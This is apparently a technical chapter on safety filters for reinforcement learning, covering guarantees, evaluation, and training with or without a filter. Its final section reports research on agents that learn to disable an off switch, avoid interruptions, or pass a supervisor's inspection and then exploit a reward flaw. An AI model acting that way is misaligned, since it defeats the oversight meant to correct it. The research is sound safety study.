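A guarantee that comes from data needs a second probability. Hashimoto and colleagues use ε for the limit on the chance that the machine leaves the set within N steps, and η for the confidence that the calculation is correct. With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.95, at least 95 percent of datasets collected in the same way would lead to a set that keeps the machine inside for N steps with a probability of at least 99 percent. The other datasets could give a worse set without any warning.

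An average guarantee, such as a budget for expected damage or a long-run limit on critic errors, is weaker still.

Small probabilities also accumulate. Suppose a filter has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an error at each step, independently of the others, and runs ten times a second. An hour contains 36,000 steps, so the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)³⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 30 percent

Over ten hours, the chance of at least one error rises to 97 percent. Keeping it below 1 in 1,000 per hour requires an error rate of about 1 in 36 million steps. Real errors often come in clusters. If they came in runs of ten steps, or one second, at the same average rate, only about 3.5 percent of hours would contain any errors. But one wrong acceptance may have no effect on the car, while a full second of them could use up more than 10 m of margin.

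### How much a clean test shows

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a test that had no failures. For large n, this rate is close to 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
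| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

The five clean races with the verified certificate and the ten clean runs of the four-legged robot could therefore have occurred even with high failure rates. The robot comparison is also weak evidence that the learned filter is better. If the two filters were equally safe, all three collisions in the twenty runs would fall under the ordinary filter by chance about 10 percent of the time. The 1,000 simulated flights are stronger evidence, but only for the kinds of error included in the simulator.

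A trial here means a whole run from a fresh start. Counting every control step as a trial would turn an hour of driving into 36,000 tests, even though most steps are nearly the same as the one before. The runs must also represent the conditions in which people will use the machine, since a thousand tests on dry roads don't show how the car stops in the rain. If engineers adjust the filter after a failed test, they need new runs to measure the new version.

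Tests that deliberately search for failures can uncover a bad assumption much faster than random runs, but the share of these tests that fail is not an estimate of the failure rate in normal use.

### What an evaluation should report

Someone deciding whether to use a filter needs more than the number of crashes it allowed.

| Result | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Success, timeout and failure, with and without the filter | Same starting states and disturbances for both |
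| Intervention rate | Share of steps changed, and the size of the changes |
| False alarms and missed unsafe actions | Simulate what would have followed each proposed action |
| Smallest margin | Lowest value in every run, and the lowest overall |
| Delay | Longest time from sensor reading to actuator movement |
| Slack | Share of steps with positive slack, and its highest value |
| Success after recovery | Share of interventions after which the machine safely finishes its task |

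Running the policy without a filter shows whether the test was dangerous. In the quadcopter simulations, every unfiltered flight ended unsafely at the lower error level, so there were failures for the filters to prevent. Timeouts need to be counted separately from collisions because a robot that never moves can avoid collisions without finishing its task. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same principle to car perception, where a monitor should improve safety without making the system less available.

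A high intervention rate can mean that the policy is dangerous or that the filter is too cautious. To tell the difference, engineers can return a simulator to the state before each intervention, execute the rejected action, and apply the best available backup policy. If this avoids failure, the intervention was a false alarm. Some false alarms are intentional, such as when the car's projection filter brakes early and gently.

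Most of a safety filter's interventions can be false alarms even when its error rates look low. Suppose 1 in 10,000 proposed actions is unsafe, and the filter blocks 99 percent of the unsafe actions but also 1 percent of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 actions, it will block about one unsafe action and 100 safe ones. Fewer than one intervention in 100 is necessary, and operators may be tempted to switch the filter off.

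Averages are a poor guide to the margin. In the five simulated races, the filtered car's closest approach to an obstacle averaged 0.68 m, with a standard deviation just as large, so some races were probably much closer than others. The smallest margin can simply reflect where a run started. In the spacecraft simulation, all three filtered controllers had the same minimum margin because every run started at that value, almost on the edge of the safe set. Only the record of the barrier condition showed that one of the controllers had ignored the computing delay.

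The report should state which guarantee the results support. *Pose-Parameterized Motion Planning and CBF-QP Self-Collision Filtering for a Long-Reach Drilling Boom* (2026) claims a proof for an idealised model in continuous time. It supplements the proof by recalculating the clearances after each run, but states that this is not an unconditional guarantee for the physical machine.

A machine that avoids the first failure may still be in difficulty. *Physical AI* describes a robot that carries a mug towards a restricted area. The filter blocks the movement, and the robot can set the mug down if it finds a suitable surface within reach. Before it continues, it has to check that the area is clear, the mug is stable and it can still complete the task. If it then repeats the blocked movement, the filter must stop it again.

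## Training with the filter or adding it afterwards

The methods described so far add the filter to a finished base policy. Developers can also train the policy with the filter on, then either keep the filter in deployment or remove it. A policy trained without the filter has no experience of being corrected, but training with the filter on keeps the policy from experiencing the results of its unsafe actions.

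### The filter as part of the environment

Oh and colleagues analyse the case where the filter is always on. Let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes a in state s. Proposing a then yields the reward for φ(s, a) and leads to the state that φ(s, a) produces. These rewards and transitions define a new environment, the filtered decision process, in which an ordinary learning algorithm can train without any information about the filter.

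Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, meaning a least-restrictive one that makes no mistakes. In every state of the largest safe set Ω*:

- whatever the policy proposes, the executed action is safe
- if the proposed action is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged

With such a filter, training never leaves Ω*, and any algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this type also converges in the filtered one. The executed policy's reward then approaches that of the best policy that never fails.

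The proof compares two equations. Let J(s) be the highest expected total reward from state s, with γ, slightly below 1, discounting later rewards. In the filtered process,

J(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[J(s′)] }

where s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a). For a learner that may choose only safe actions,

J(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[J(s′)] }

In any state s, the filter φ never outputs an unsafe action and leaves every safe proposal unchanged, so its possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. Both maxima are therefore taken over the same actions. Each equation has only one solution, so the two values of J are equal.

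In the coarse car model, the car at speed 2 with 5 cells left may brake or hold its speed. If the filter turns "accelerate" into "hold", the policy can propose three actions, but the car will only brake or hold. A safe policy could choose between the same two actions.

The theorem has four conditions:

1. Every training episode starts in Ω*.
2. The environment's behaviour and the rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded. Standard convergence proofs need this, and gradually wearing brakes would break it.
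3. A perfect filter exists and stays the same throughout training and deployment.
4. The functions involved are measurable, a technical requirement that keeps the probabilities well defined.

The learning algorithm must also meet its own requirements, such as exploring enough. The result applies to the end of training and does not estimate how long training takes.

### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated two-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium, a set of benchmark tasks. In one task the car drives to a goal among pillars, and in the other it circles quickly inside a square of walls. They tested two filters, one that simulates a learned backup policy until the car stops and one that uses a learned safety critic.

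With the simulating filter, the car had no violations in five training runs on each task. The critic-based filter allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two unfiltered methods, one that set a limit on expected damage and one that ended each episode at the first violation. The filtered policies earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. On the circling task, the policy trained with the simulating filter earned clearly more reward and learned faster, probably because the fastest driving is close to the walls and the filter prevented many crashes that would have wasted training time.

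These results fit the theorem but do not test it fully, because neither filter is known to be perfect and nobody has computed the best safe reward for these tasks. The violation counts leave out any violations during the training of the filter's own networks, which took 2 million simulated steps, compared with 100,000 or 150,000 for the driving policy.

A shield has a similar effect in a small grid world with slippery ground and lava. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the shielded learners reached high reward early, with few violations. The unshielded learner also reached a reasonable reward but was still falling into the lava at the end of training.

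### What an over-cautious filter costs

If the filter protects a smaller safe set than Ω*, the same argument holds, but the policy approaches only the best behaviour that the filter permits. For the car that can see 30 m ahead, a filter that assumes braking of 4 m/s² instead of 5 lowers the top speed from about 17.3 to 15.5 m/s, an 11 percent loss that training cannot recover.

An experiment in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this drawback with a learned filter. When the researchers removed a regularisation term from the filter's training, the filter still worked well, but the policy performed worse at balancing and moving a pole on a cart. They attribute this to the filter being valid but too restrictive.

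Oh and colleagues therefore recommend training and deploying with the most permissive safe filter available, although the margin that slows the car by 11 percent also lets it stop on a wet road.

### Adding a filter to a finished policy

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared using a filter during both training and deployment with adding the same filter only after training. Two simulated four-legged robots each tried to reach the other's end of a field, and a robot that fell, left the field or caused a collision lost immediately. The researchers trained policies with four conventional safety methods, then tested each with and without the filter.

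Adding the filter after training raised the share of games without a violation by up to 22.4 percentage points. Win rates changed by at most 7.4 points, even though a violation loses the game. The policy trained with the filter won 76.5 percent of its games, compared with 53.5 percent for the best policy that had the filter added afterwards. According to Wu and colleagues, the policies trained without the filter kept proposing unsafe actions in some states, and the constant corrections made them play worse.

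In a second version, one robot attacked and the other defended. Adding a filter after training cut the strongest conventional policy's win rate from 68.1 percent to 46.0 percent and did not improve its share of safe games.

Wu and colleagues also extend the theorem to two-player games. If both players have perfect filters and the filtered game reaches an equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching to another safe policy. Wu and colleagues do not establish whether this holds for imperfect filters, including the learned one in their experiments.

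The gap was smaller for a drone in Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), *Safety Filtering While Training*. The drone had to follow a figure-eight that ran slightly outside its permitted region, so it could not track the path perfectly and stay within bounds. A policy trained without the filter scored 222.1 out of a possible 250 but broke the limits, and adding the filter afterwards lowered its score to 200.2. The best policy trained with the filter scored 214.1.

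Much of that difference disappeared when the unfiltered training included a penalty for breaking the limits. The policy trained this way scored 210.3 with the filter added, and scores varied by about 14 points across runs and starting positions. Results on a real drone were similar: filtered training beat plain training by 20 percent but beat training with a violation penalty by only 1.5 percent.

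The filter's benefit was clearest during training, when the drone broke a limit on 82.8 percent of steps without the filter and on 0.22 percent with it. The remaining violations came from softened constraints. To meet the theorem's first condition, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues drew random starting states and discarded any from which the filter could not find a safe plan.

In the simple simulator, each training step took five times as long to compute with the filter, but the learner needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a score of 200. In a more detailed simulator, where the simulation took most of the time, the filter added about 14 percent to the computing time of each step.

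### Action aliasing

By the theorem, the filtered process has a good solution, but a learner may still struggle to find it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies a difficulty it calls action aliasing, in which the filter turns several proposed actions into the same executed action.

At 12 m from the wall and 10 m/s, the car's projection filter with α = 1 allows only accelerations of −4 m/s² or less. Proposals of +1, 0 and −3 m/s² all become −4. All three lead to the same next state and reward, so nothing in the data shows that −3 was nearly safe and +1 was not.

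Many learning algorithms improve a policy by following the slope of an ordinary reward critic. Suppose that the best action for the task is −4.5 m/s² and that the value of executing action a is

q(a) = −(a + 4.5)²

The policy currently proposes +1, and the filter computes φ(a) = min(a, −4). Developers can put the filter in one of two places.

When the filter is part of the environment, the critic learns the value of each proposal a as q(min(a, −4)). This value is q(−4) = −0.25 for every proposal above −4, so the critic's slope at +1 is zero and the policy does not change.

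**Inside the policy.** The critic scores only executed actions, and the learning algorithm passes the gradient back through the filter. By the chain rule, the slope is

q′(φ(a)) × φ′(a) = −1 × 0 = 0

The first factor is negative, which means braking harder than −4 would earn more. But a small change in the proposal does not change the executed action, so the second factor is zero, which makes the product zero and removes this information.

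With several action variables, projection removes only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set. A driving policy could still learn to steer better while the filter controls the brakes. At a corner of the safe set, where two or more limits apply at once, the filter removes more of the gradient.

Randomness in the policy's proposals can help only when they are already close to the filter's limit. If the proposals vary around −3 m/s² with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², about 16 percent fall below −4 m/s², and the learner can discover from them that braking harder increases the reward. If they vary around +1 m/s² with the same standard deviation, fewer than one in 3 million fall below −4 m/s².

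### Choosing where to put the filter

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same for both placements of the filter. The training updates are also identical for a common family of algorithms that choose actions at random and use a critic that scores only states. The two placements differ for policies that always propose the same action in the same state.

Both kinds of gradient vanish in theory, but a learned critic is never perfectly flat, and its errors can leave enough slope to move the policy, whereas the zero in the filter's own derivative is exact. Markgraf and colleagues compared putting the filter in the environment with putting it inside the policy on a pendulum, a quadcopter, a navigation task and a building's energy system. Results on the pendulum were similar, but putting the filter in the environment was clearly better on the other three, partly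 because several runs with the filter inside the policy never converged.

The usual remedy is to penalise each correction in proportion to its squared size:

penalty = w (a − φ(a))²

In the car example with w = 1, a proposal of +1 now has a slope of −10, which pushes it towards harder braking. At −3.9 the slope is only −0.2, and at the edge, −4, it is zero. A penalty on the current correction alone can therefore bring the proposal to −4 but not to −4.5.

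Markgraf and colleagues add a second critic, which estimates total present and future penalties. An action just inside the edge may lead to another correction soon after, so this critic can keep a useful slope beyond −4. The second critic worked best where the safest actions were also good for the task. In the navigation task, where the shortest route passed close to obstacles, the simpler penalty did better.

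Putting the filter inside the policy, with the better of these two remedies, matched or beat putting a penalised filter in the environment on every task, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. For most teams, starting with the filter in the environment is sensible because it needs no change to the learning algorithm.

### What happens when the filter is removed

If −4 m/s² is the best safe action, a policy that proposes −4 and a policy that proposes +1 earn the same reward in the filtered process, because the filter changes +1 to −4. Both are optimal under the theorem, which applies to the policy and filter together. Without the filter, the policy that proposes +1 would accelerate the car into the wall.

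A policy trained with a filter can depend heavily on it. In Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), *CBF-RL*, a simulated robot trained with a filter reached its goal in 98.8 percent of 1,000 test environments with the filter on, but only 38.7 percent with it removed. A robot trained without any safety measures did better than that, succeeding in 51.4 percent.

In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026), three simulated robots had to cross an arena with four obstacles. A standard learner trained with the safety filter in the environment had no collisions during training, but when the researchers switched the filter off, at least one robot collided in 98.3 percent of episodes.

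A policy trained with a safety filter can become unsafe when the filter is removed. This is partly due to aliasing, because the critic credits unsafe proposals with what the corrected actions achieved. The filter also keeps the robots away from near-collisions during training, so the policy has no relevant experience if it drifts into one without the filter.

### Penalising interventions

Penalizing corrections during training encourages the learner to propose safe actions itself, though it may also reward other ways of avoiding corrections. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied the penalty's weight for the drone. The scores below exclude the penalty.

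| Penalty weight w | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The weight that gave the best score with the filter left the drone barely able to track its path without it. A weight of 10 removed most of this dependence and lowered the score only slightly. But the score measures only path tracking, and all these policies broke the safety limits without the filter. Higher weights reduced the violations but didn't eliminate them.

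The right weight also varies between tasks. Markgraf and colleagues found that large penalties could badly hurt performance on the pendulum task. In the navigation task, every remedy they tried made the results slightly worse for stochastic policies.

The reward does not need a safety penalty if the filter will stay in place after training. *FAITH* (2026), a method for machines with many state variables, trains the policy through a learned filter with no safety term in the reward, then deploys them together.

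### Rewards based on the barrier function

Yang and colleagues' method, CBF-RL, uses a control barrier function twice during training: once to filter the actions and once to score the proposals. With a_π for the proposal and a_safe for the filtered action, the added reward is

min(dh/dt + αh, 0) + exp(−‖a_π − a_safe‖²/σ²) − 1

where dh/dt is the rate that the proposal would have caused. The first term is zero if the proposal satisfies the barrier condition and grows more negative the further it falls short. The rest penalises the size of the correction but never drops below −1, so a huge correction cannot swamp the reward for the task.

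For the car at 12 m with σ = 1, a proposal of +1 m/s² gives −10 from the first term and almost −1 from the second. A proposal of −3.9 m/s² gives −0.2 and −0.01, and a proposal of −4 m/s² gives zero for both. The learner now receives a different signal for each proposal, even though the filter executes −4 m/s² every time.

In the 1,000 test environments, the policy trained this way succeeded in 99.0 percent with the filter and 92.7 percent without it. Most of the improvement without the filter seems to come from the reward, because a policy trained with the barrier reward and no filter succeeded in 91.9 percent. Training with both had a clearer advantage when the robot's motion included random disturbances, with 91.7 percent success against 87.6 percent. Filtering also prevented violations during training and made learning faster.

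Yang and colleagues then trained a policy for a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran it on the real robot without a filter. The robot walked around obstacles when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed steps 0.3 m high, whereas with a policy trained without the barrier terms, the robot caught its feet and stumbled. They report no failure rate for these demonstrations, and even in the simpler simulation, about 7 percent of runs without the filter failed.

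Crowded spaces are harder for policies trained with CBF-RL. In Gadipudi and colleagues' tests with three robots that control their own acceleration, these policies collided in 23 to 67 percent of episodes. With four obstacles, they reached few of their goals, even with the filter on. The barrier reward penalises moving towards any obstacle, and in a crowded crossing every route leads towards one. Gadipudi and colleagues ran this comparison themselves and chose the reward's weight by trying three values, with one training run each, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

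### Distilling the filter into the policy

A filter for a team of robots can be difficult to keep in use because it needs every robot's position and proposed action, and the number of pairs to keep apart grows from 3 with three robots to 190 with twenty. At twenty robots, Gadipudi and colleagues' filter took 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available. A trained policy took 0.6 milliseconds on each robot and needed no communication.

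They train such a policy in two ways at once:

1. The policy learns from the actions that the robots executed, ignoring the original proposals. It imitates these safe actions and gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected. The critic never has to guess the value of an action that nobody tried.
2. The software invents states in which robots are close to each other, to a wall or to an obstacle. It asks the filter what it would do there and trains the policy to give the same answer. No robot has to enter these states.

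The second step is filter distillation. The table shows what each part contributes when the filter is off. All policies were trained with three robots, and the last two columns show the same policies controlling sixteen.

| Training method | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots | Robots reaching their goal, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 98.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
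| Executed actions only | 8.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Standard learner and distillation | 0% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| Executed actions and distillation | 0% | 7.0% | 99.6% |

Learning from executed actions resolves most of the aliasing, but only distillation supplies the missing data. Each figure is based on 300 episodes, so a result of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1 percent.

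The sixteen robots in the table all had to cross the middle of the arena. When starts and goals were random instead, the full method had no collisions with up to eight robots. Collisions occurred in less than 1 percent of episodes with up to sixteen robots and in 3.3 percent with twenty. In the harder crossing layout, doubling the distillation weight cut the collision rate for sixteen robots from 7.0 to 1.3 percent, while reducing the weight to a fifth of its original value raised the rate to 36 percent. All of these settings had looked equally safe with three robots.

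Distillation also gives a partial guarantee. If the policy's actions never violate the barrier condition by more than ν, the certificate cannot fall below −ν/α, as with the slack variables in the previous section. With α = 3 per second and a safety margin of 7.5 cm around obstacles, the policy can violate the condition by just under 0.225 m/s at every step without a collision. The error measured in training also limits the chance of a collision, if the invented states cover those the robots encounter in use.

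This guarantee applies to robots that set their velocity directly. For robots that control their acceleration, including those in the table, the time between control steps can use up almost all of the equivalent margin, so Gadipudi and colleagues rely on tests. Distillation also copies any mistake in the filter's model.

Of 18 flights with three or five small drones and no filter, 17 ended without contact. In the other, two drones met in a narrow opening and the policy steered them into each other. The drones had followed their commands accurately, so the policy was at fault, and a working filter should have prevented the collision.

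### Matching the arrangement to the machine

If the filter can run on the finished machine, the best default is to train with it and keep it running after deployment. The policy then learns what it can achieve under correction, and the safety argument does not depend on how well it learned. Training with the filter is especially valuable on real hardware, where each violation could break something. A moderate penalty on corrections is worth trying because it may help the policy learn and reduce the harm if the filter fails.

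Adding a filter afterwards makes sense when the policy can't be retrained, and it can be enough if the policy rarely proposes unsafe actions. If the policy depends on manoeuvres that the filter blocks, performance is likely to drop and the machine may jerk back and forth, so it is worth testing the policy and filter together on the actual task before relying on them.

Removing the filter makes sense for machines that cannot run it fast enough or cannot get the information it needs, provided their occasional failures are tolerable. Small drones in a padded laboratory meet these conditions more easily than cars. Developers who remove the filter should use a barrier reward or distillation, and should run all acceptance tests with the filter off and at least as many robots as they plan to deploy.

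The filter may also change after training, for example when engineers widen a margin after an incident. The policy then runs in a different environment from the one it trained in, and the theorem no longer covers it. A wider margin may still be the safer choice, but the policy needs retesting and possibly more training.

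## Whether the policy learns to avoid the filter

Training with a filter can teach a policy to propose safer actions, but it can also teach the policy to avoid places where the filter acts or to switch the filter off.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot earns more for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting boxes indoors, so it should go outside. But half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so it may learn to stay indoors, even though its designers set the right reward for each task.

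Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy, not as an event in its environment. Let I(s) be the probability that state s calls for an interruption, and θ the share of these calls that take effect. The robot then executes action a with probability

θ I(s) π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a|s)

where π is the base policy and π_INT is the policy that takes over. This works like a switching filter that acts at random. Engineers can add such a rule to any policy, but *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that it may change what the policy learns. A learner is safely interruptible if it still arrives at the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

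Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa does not. Both algorithms estimate Q(s, a), which here means the expected total reward after action a in state s, not a safety margin. Q-learning updates its estimate as if the best action will follow, whereas Sarsa uses the action that did follow, even if an interruption forced it.

Their counterexample is a robot that can get a reward of 1 per step by passing through a state where interruptions happen, or 0.9 per step by avoiding it. With a discount factor of 0.5, the total discounted rewards are 2 and 1.8. If at least half of the visits to that state lead to an interruption, the first total drops to 1.75 or less, and Sarsa learns to avoid the state.

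### Two ways to avoid correction

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis to any mechanism that changes actions. Their modified-action Markov decision process has the usual states, actions, transitions and rewards, plus a function

P_A(a | π, s)

P_A is the probability that the machine executes action a in state s when its policy is π. Without a filter, P_A equals π(a|s). Masking is another special case. Because P_A depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who inspects the policy's network or tests the policy in a simulator before letting it act.

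Langlois and Everitt identify two incentives that training can create:

- An adversarial state incentive favours policies that steer towards states where the filter acts less, for example by disabling an off switch.
- An adversarial policy incentive favours policies whose own output keeps the filter from acting in the current state, for example by passing a supervisor's inspection.

The word "adversarial" can mislead, because the second definition also covers a car that proposes gentler acceleration because its filter would reject anything stronger.

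Either incentive can arise without the policy detecting the filter. *Discovering Agents* (2022) uses a version of the model in which each decision depends on the state and cannot depend on whether the filter will change it. Training still produces the incentive because it reinforces whatever earned more reward.

### Which learning objectives create the incentives

The most direct objective maximises the total reward observed during training. Evolution strategies do this by testing many variants of a policy and moving towards those that score well. The observed reward includes the effects of every override, so this objective allows both incentives.

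Q-learning looks for values that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

Here a is the action the machine executed, and the reward and the next state s′ depend only on that action. The maximum is the value of the best next action, whether or not the filter would allow it. P_A does not appear in the equation, so the solution is the same with or without a filter, and neither incentive arises.

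Sarsa replaces the maximum with the value of one particular next action. In virtual Sarsa, this is the action the policy would propose, so P_A again has no effect. In empirical Sarsa, it is the executed action, so the values include future overrides. The policy still chooses its current action as if the machine were certain to execute it. Empirical Sarsa therefore allows the state incentive but not the policy incentive.

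Empirical Sarsa may also have no stable solution. Suppose action 1 gives a reward of 2, action 2 gives a reward of −2, and both end the episode. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and allows another choice. The filter replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the policy always chooses action 3. If the policy sometimes chooses another action, action 3 is worth more than 2, so the policy should always choose it. Once it does, the filter replaces it and the value of action 3 falls to −0.8, so the policy should switch to action 1.

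All these results assume that the software credits each outcome to the executed action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this for training a critic. If the software records the proposed action instead, overrides become part of the environment, and even Q-learning accounts for them. Oh and colleagues set up their filtered process this way, so their optimality theorem doesn't conflict with these results. The theorem also assumes a perfect filter that never changes, so it doesn't cover a filter that the policy can disable.

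### Three routes to a goal

Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal, with no discounting. It can choose between three routes:

- The short route takes 4 steps and passes through a doorway. If someone is behind the door, the filter replaces "go" with "wait". This happens at random on 80 percent of attempts, so the robot needs five attempts on average, and the trip takes 8 steps.
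- The long route avoids the doorway and takes 6 steps.
- The third route makes a detour to a button that disables the filter, then goes through the doorway. It takes 5 steps in all.

On the short route, the robot takes two steps to reach the doorway, one to go through it, and one more to reach the goal. Q-learning therefore values the doorway at −2 and the whole route at −4. It learns that waiting wastes a step, but calculates these values as if the robot will not have to wait in future.

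Empirical Sarsa includes the waits in the doorway's value, V:

V = 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × (−1 + V)

The solution is V = −6, which makes the short route worth −8.

| Learner | Short route | Long route | Button route | Choice | Average steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning or virtual Sarsa | −4 | −6 | −5 | Short | 8 |
| Empirical Sarsa | −8 | −6 | −5 | Button | 5 |
| Reward maximisation | −8 | −6 | −5 | Button | 5 |

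Q-learning leaves the filter on, but the robot spends half of its average trip waiting. Q-learning will not choose the long route no matter how much more it trains, even though that route would save two steps. If an engineer removes the button, the other two learners take the long route, while Q-learning still takes the short one.

The policy incentive makes no difference here, because nothing the robot proposes at the doorway would get it through sooner.

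### Experiments with a supervisor

Langlois and Everitt built a task in which the policy incentive does matter. The learner first chooses whether to do a job in simulation or in reality, and 10 percent of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the job earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality.

If the learner enters the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the learner receives a reward of −3. The average rewards below follow from these rules.

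| Learner | Task chosen | Action in simulation | Action attempted in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

The algorithms learned different policies, but each learned the same one in all 100 training runs. Choosing the real task and always completing the job honestly would have earned 1.8. Q-learning earned much less because the supervisor kept catching it. Empirical Sarsa favoured the simulated task, where nobody intervened. The evolution strategy found a policy that behaved well in the test and exploited the flaw afterwards, but it needed far more training data.

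Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low scores, because their failures show the supervisor that the reward is flawed.

They also used two small grid worlds adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In one, the learner may get stuck at an interruption point unless it first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, but a random action then replaces its choice 90 percent of the time.

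Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Virtual Sarsa's result is less certain because individual runs switched between strategies during training on the off-switch task.

It is useful for a policy to ignore changes that a safety filter makes to its actions, but harmful for it to ignore changes caused by damage the machine could have avoided. Engineers can handle both cases by recording the executed action for filter overrides and the proposed action for faults, provided they can distinguish overrides from faults.

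### When a hard filter blocks the evidence

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa require the machine to execute every action in every state infinitely often. The machine never executes the actions that a hard filter blocks, so the learner gets no data about them.

Suppose the filter now blocks the doorway on every attempt. In a table of values, "go" at the doorway keeps the initial value the programmer set. If that value is zero, it is higher than the value of any action that has incurred a step penalty, so Q-learning keeps proposing "go" and the robot keeps waiting. If the initial value is −100, Q-learning proposes other routes. It can still learn what happens when the robot goes through the doorway with the filter off, because the robot executes the action in that case. The button route is then worth −5 and the long route −6, so the robot learns to press the button.

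One remedy is to leave blocked actions out of the maximum in the Bellman equation. But the equation then depends on the filter again, so states where the filter allows more actions can have higher values, which restores the state incentive.

Orseau and Armstrong avoid the problem by letting some interruptions fail during training. Their proof allows, for example, a schedule in which the share that fails is 1/√n in a state the learner has visited n times, or one in ten after 100 visits and one in 100 after 10,000. Such failures might be acceptable in a warehouse, but not when the filter is there to keep a car from hitting a wall.

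### Neural networks and changing filters

The proofs also assume a table with a separate entry for each state and action. A neural network instead estimates the value of a blocked action from the values of other actions, and the estimate may be far too high or too low.

Leike and colleagues tested two learners that use neural networks on the off-switch task. A2C, which learns from the results of its current policy, pressed the button, while Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not. But the researchers had to change Rainbow's code to record the executed action. They also turned off its usual multi-step updates, which add up several observed rewards before using an estimate. In the whisky task, three-step updates quickly taught Rainbow to avoid the whisky, which shows that these updates made it account for changes to its later actions. The results leave out the worst quarter of the 20 training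 runs, so they may understate how erratic these learners are.

Many filtered robots train with policy-gradient algorithms, which the theory covers poorly. Langlois and Everitt tested a basic one, REINFORCE, on a choice between actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The filter favoured whichever actions the policy was least likely to choose. REINFORCE averaged a reward of −0.54, compared with −0.46 for the Q-learning and Sarsa variants and 0.55 for the evolution strategy. They left the study of its behaviour for later work.

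Langlois and Everitt's proofs differ in how much they allow the filter to change. Q-learning's equation doesn't contain the filter, so the filter may change as long as the machine keeps trying every action. Empirical Sarsa needs the filter's behaviour to settle down. *FAITH* learns its filter during training and holds it fixed only while updating the policy. The policy learns from the filtered results of its own proposals, so each update adapts it to a filter that may soon change. The proofs do not cover this case.

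Overrides can also affect a trained policy that has a memory. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, simulated a drone that avoids other aircraft using incomplete sensor data. During an override, the policy's memory keeps updating with observations from manoeuvres it did not choose. Afterwards the memory held less usable information about the task, and the risk of collision rose. Three redesigned networks track interruptions explicitly, and the best of them cut collisions after an override by 74 percent. Even if a learner ignores overrides when it estimates values, its policy may therefore still behave differently after one.

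### Learning to work with the filter

In Wu and colleagues' work, four-legged robots compete to cross a field, and their policies also learn from the filtered results of the actions they propose. Training therefore rewards adapting to the filter, but Wu and colleagues describe the outcome as cooperation. The policies learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides, and they develop feints and sudden turns earlier in training than policies trained without a filter.

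On a real robot playing against a person, the policy scored in seven of its ten attacking rounds and succeeded in seven of its ten defending rounds. It committed no safety violation in eight of the attacking rounds and nine of the defending rounds. The best results from policies trained and tested without the filter were five scoring rounds and six successful defences. With ten rounds per role, these differences could be due to chance. The simulated tournaments are stronger evidence that the policy plays well with its filter. But Wu and colleagues measured wins and safety violations, not how often the filter intervened, so the evidence that the policy learns to avoid overrides is indirect.

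The rules of the game help explain why the policy works with the filter. Any safety violation loses the game, so the policy gains nothing by getting an unsafe action past the filter. It also has no button to press, unlike the delivery robot, whose reward doesn't penalise going through the doorway when someone is behind it.

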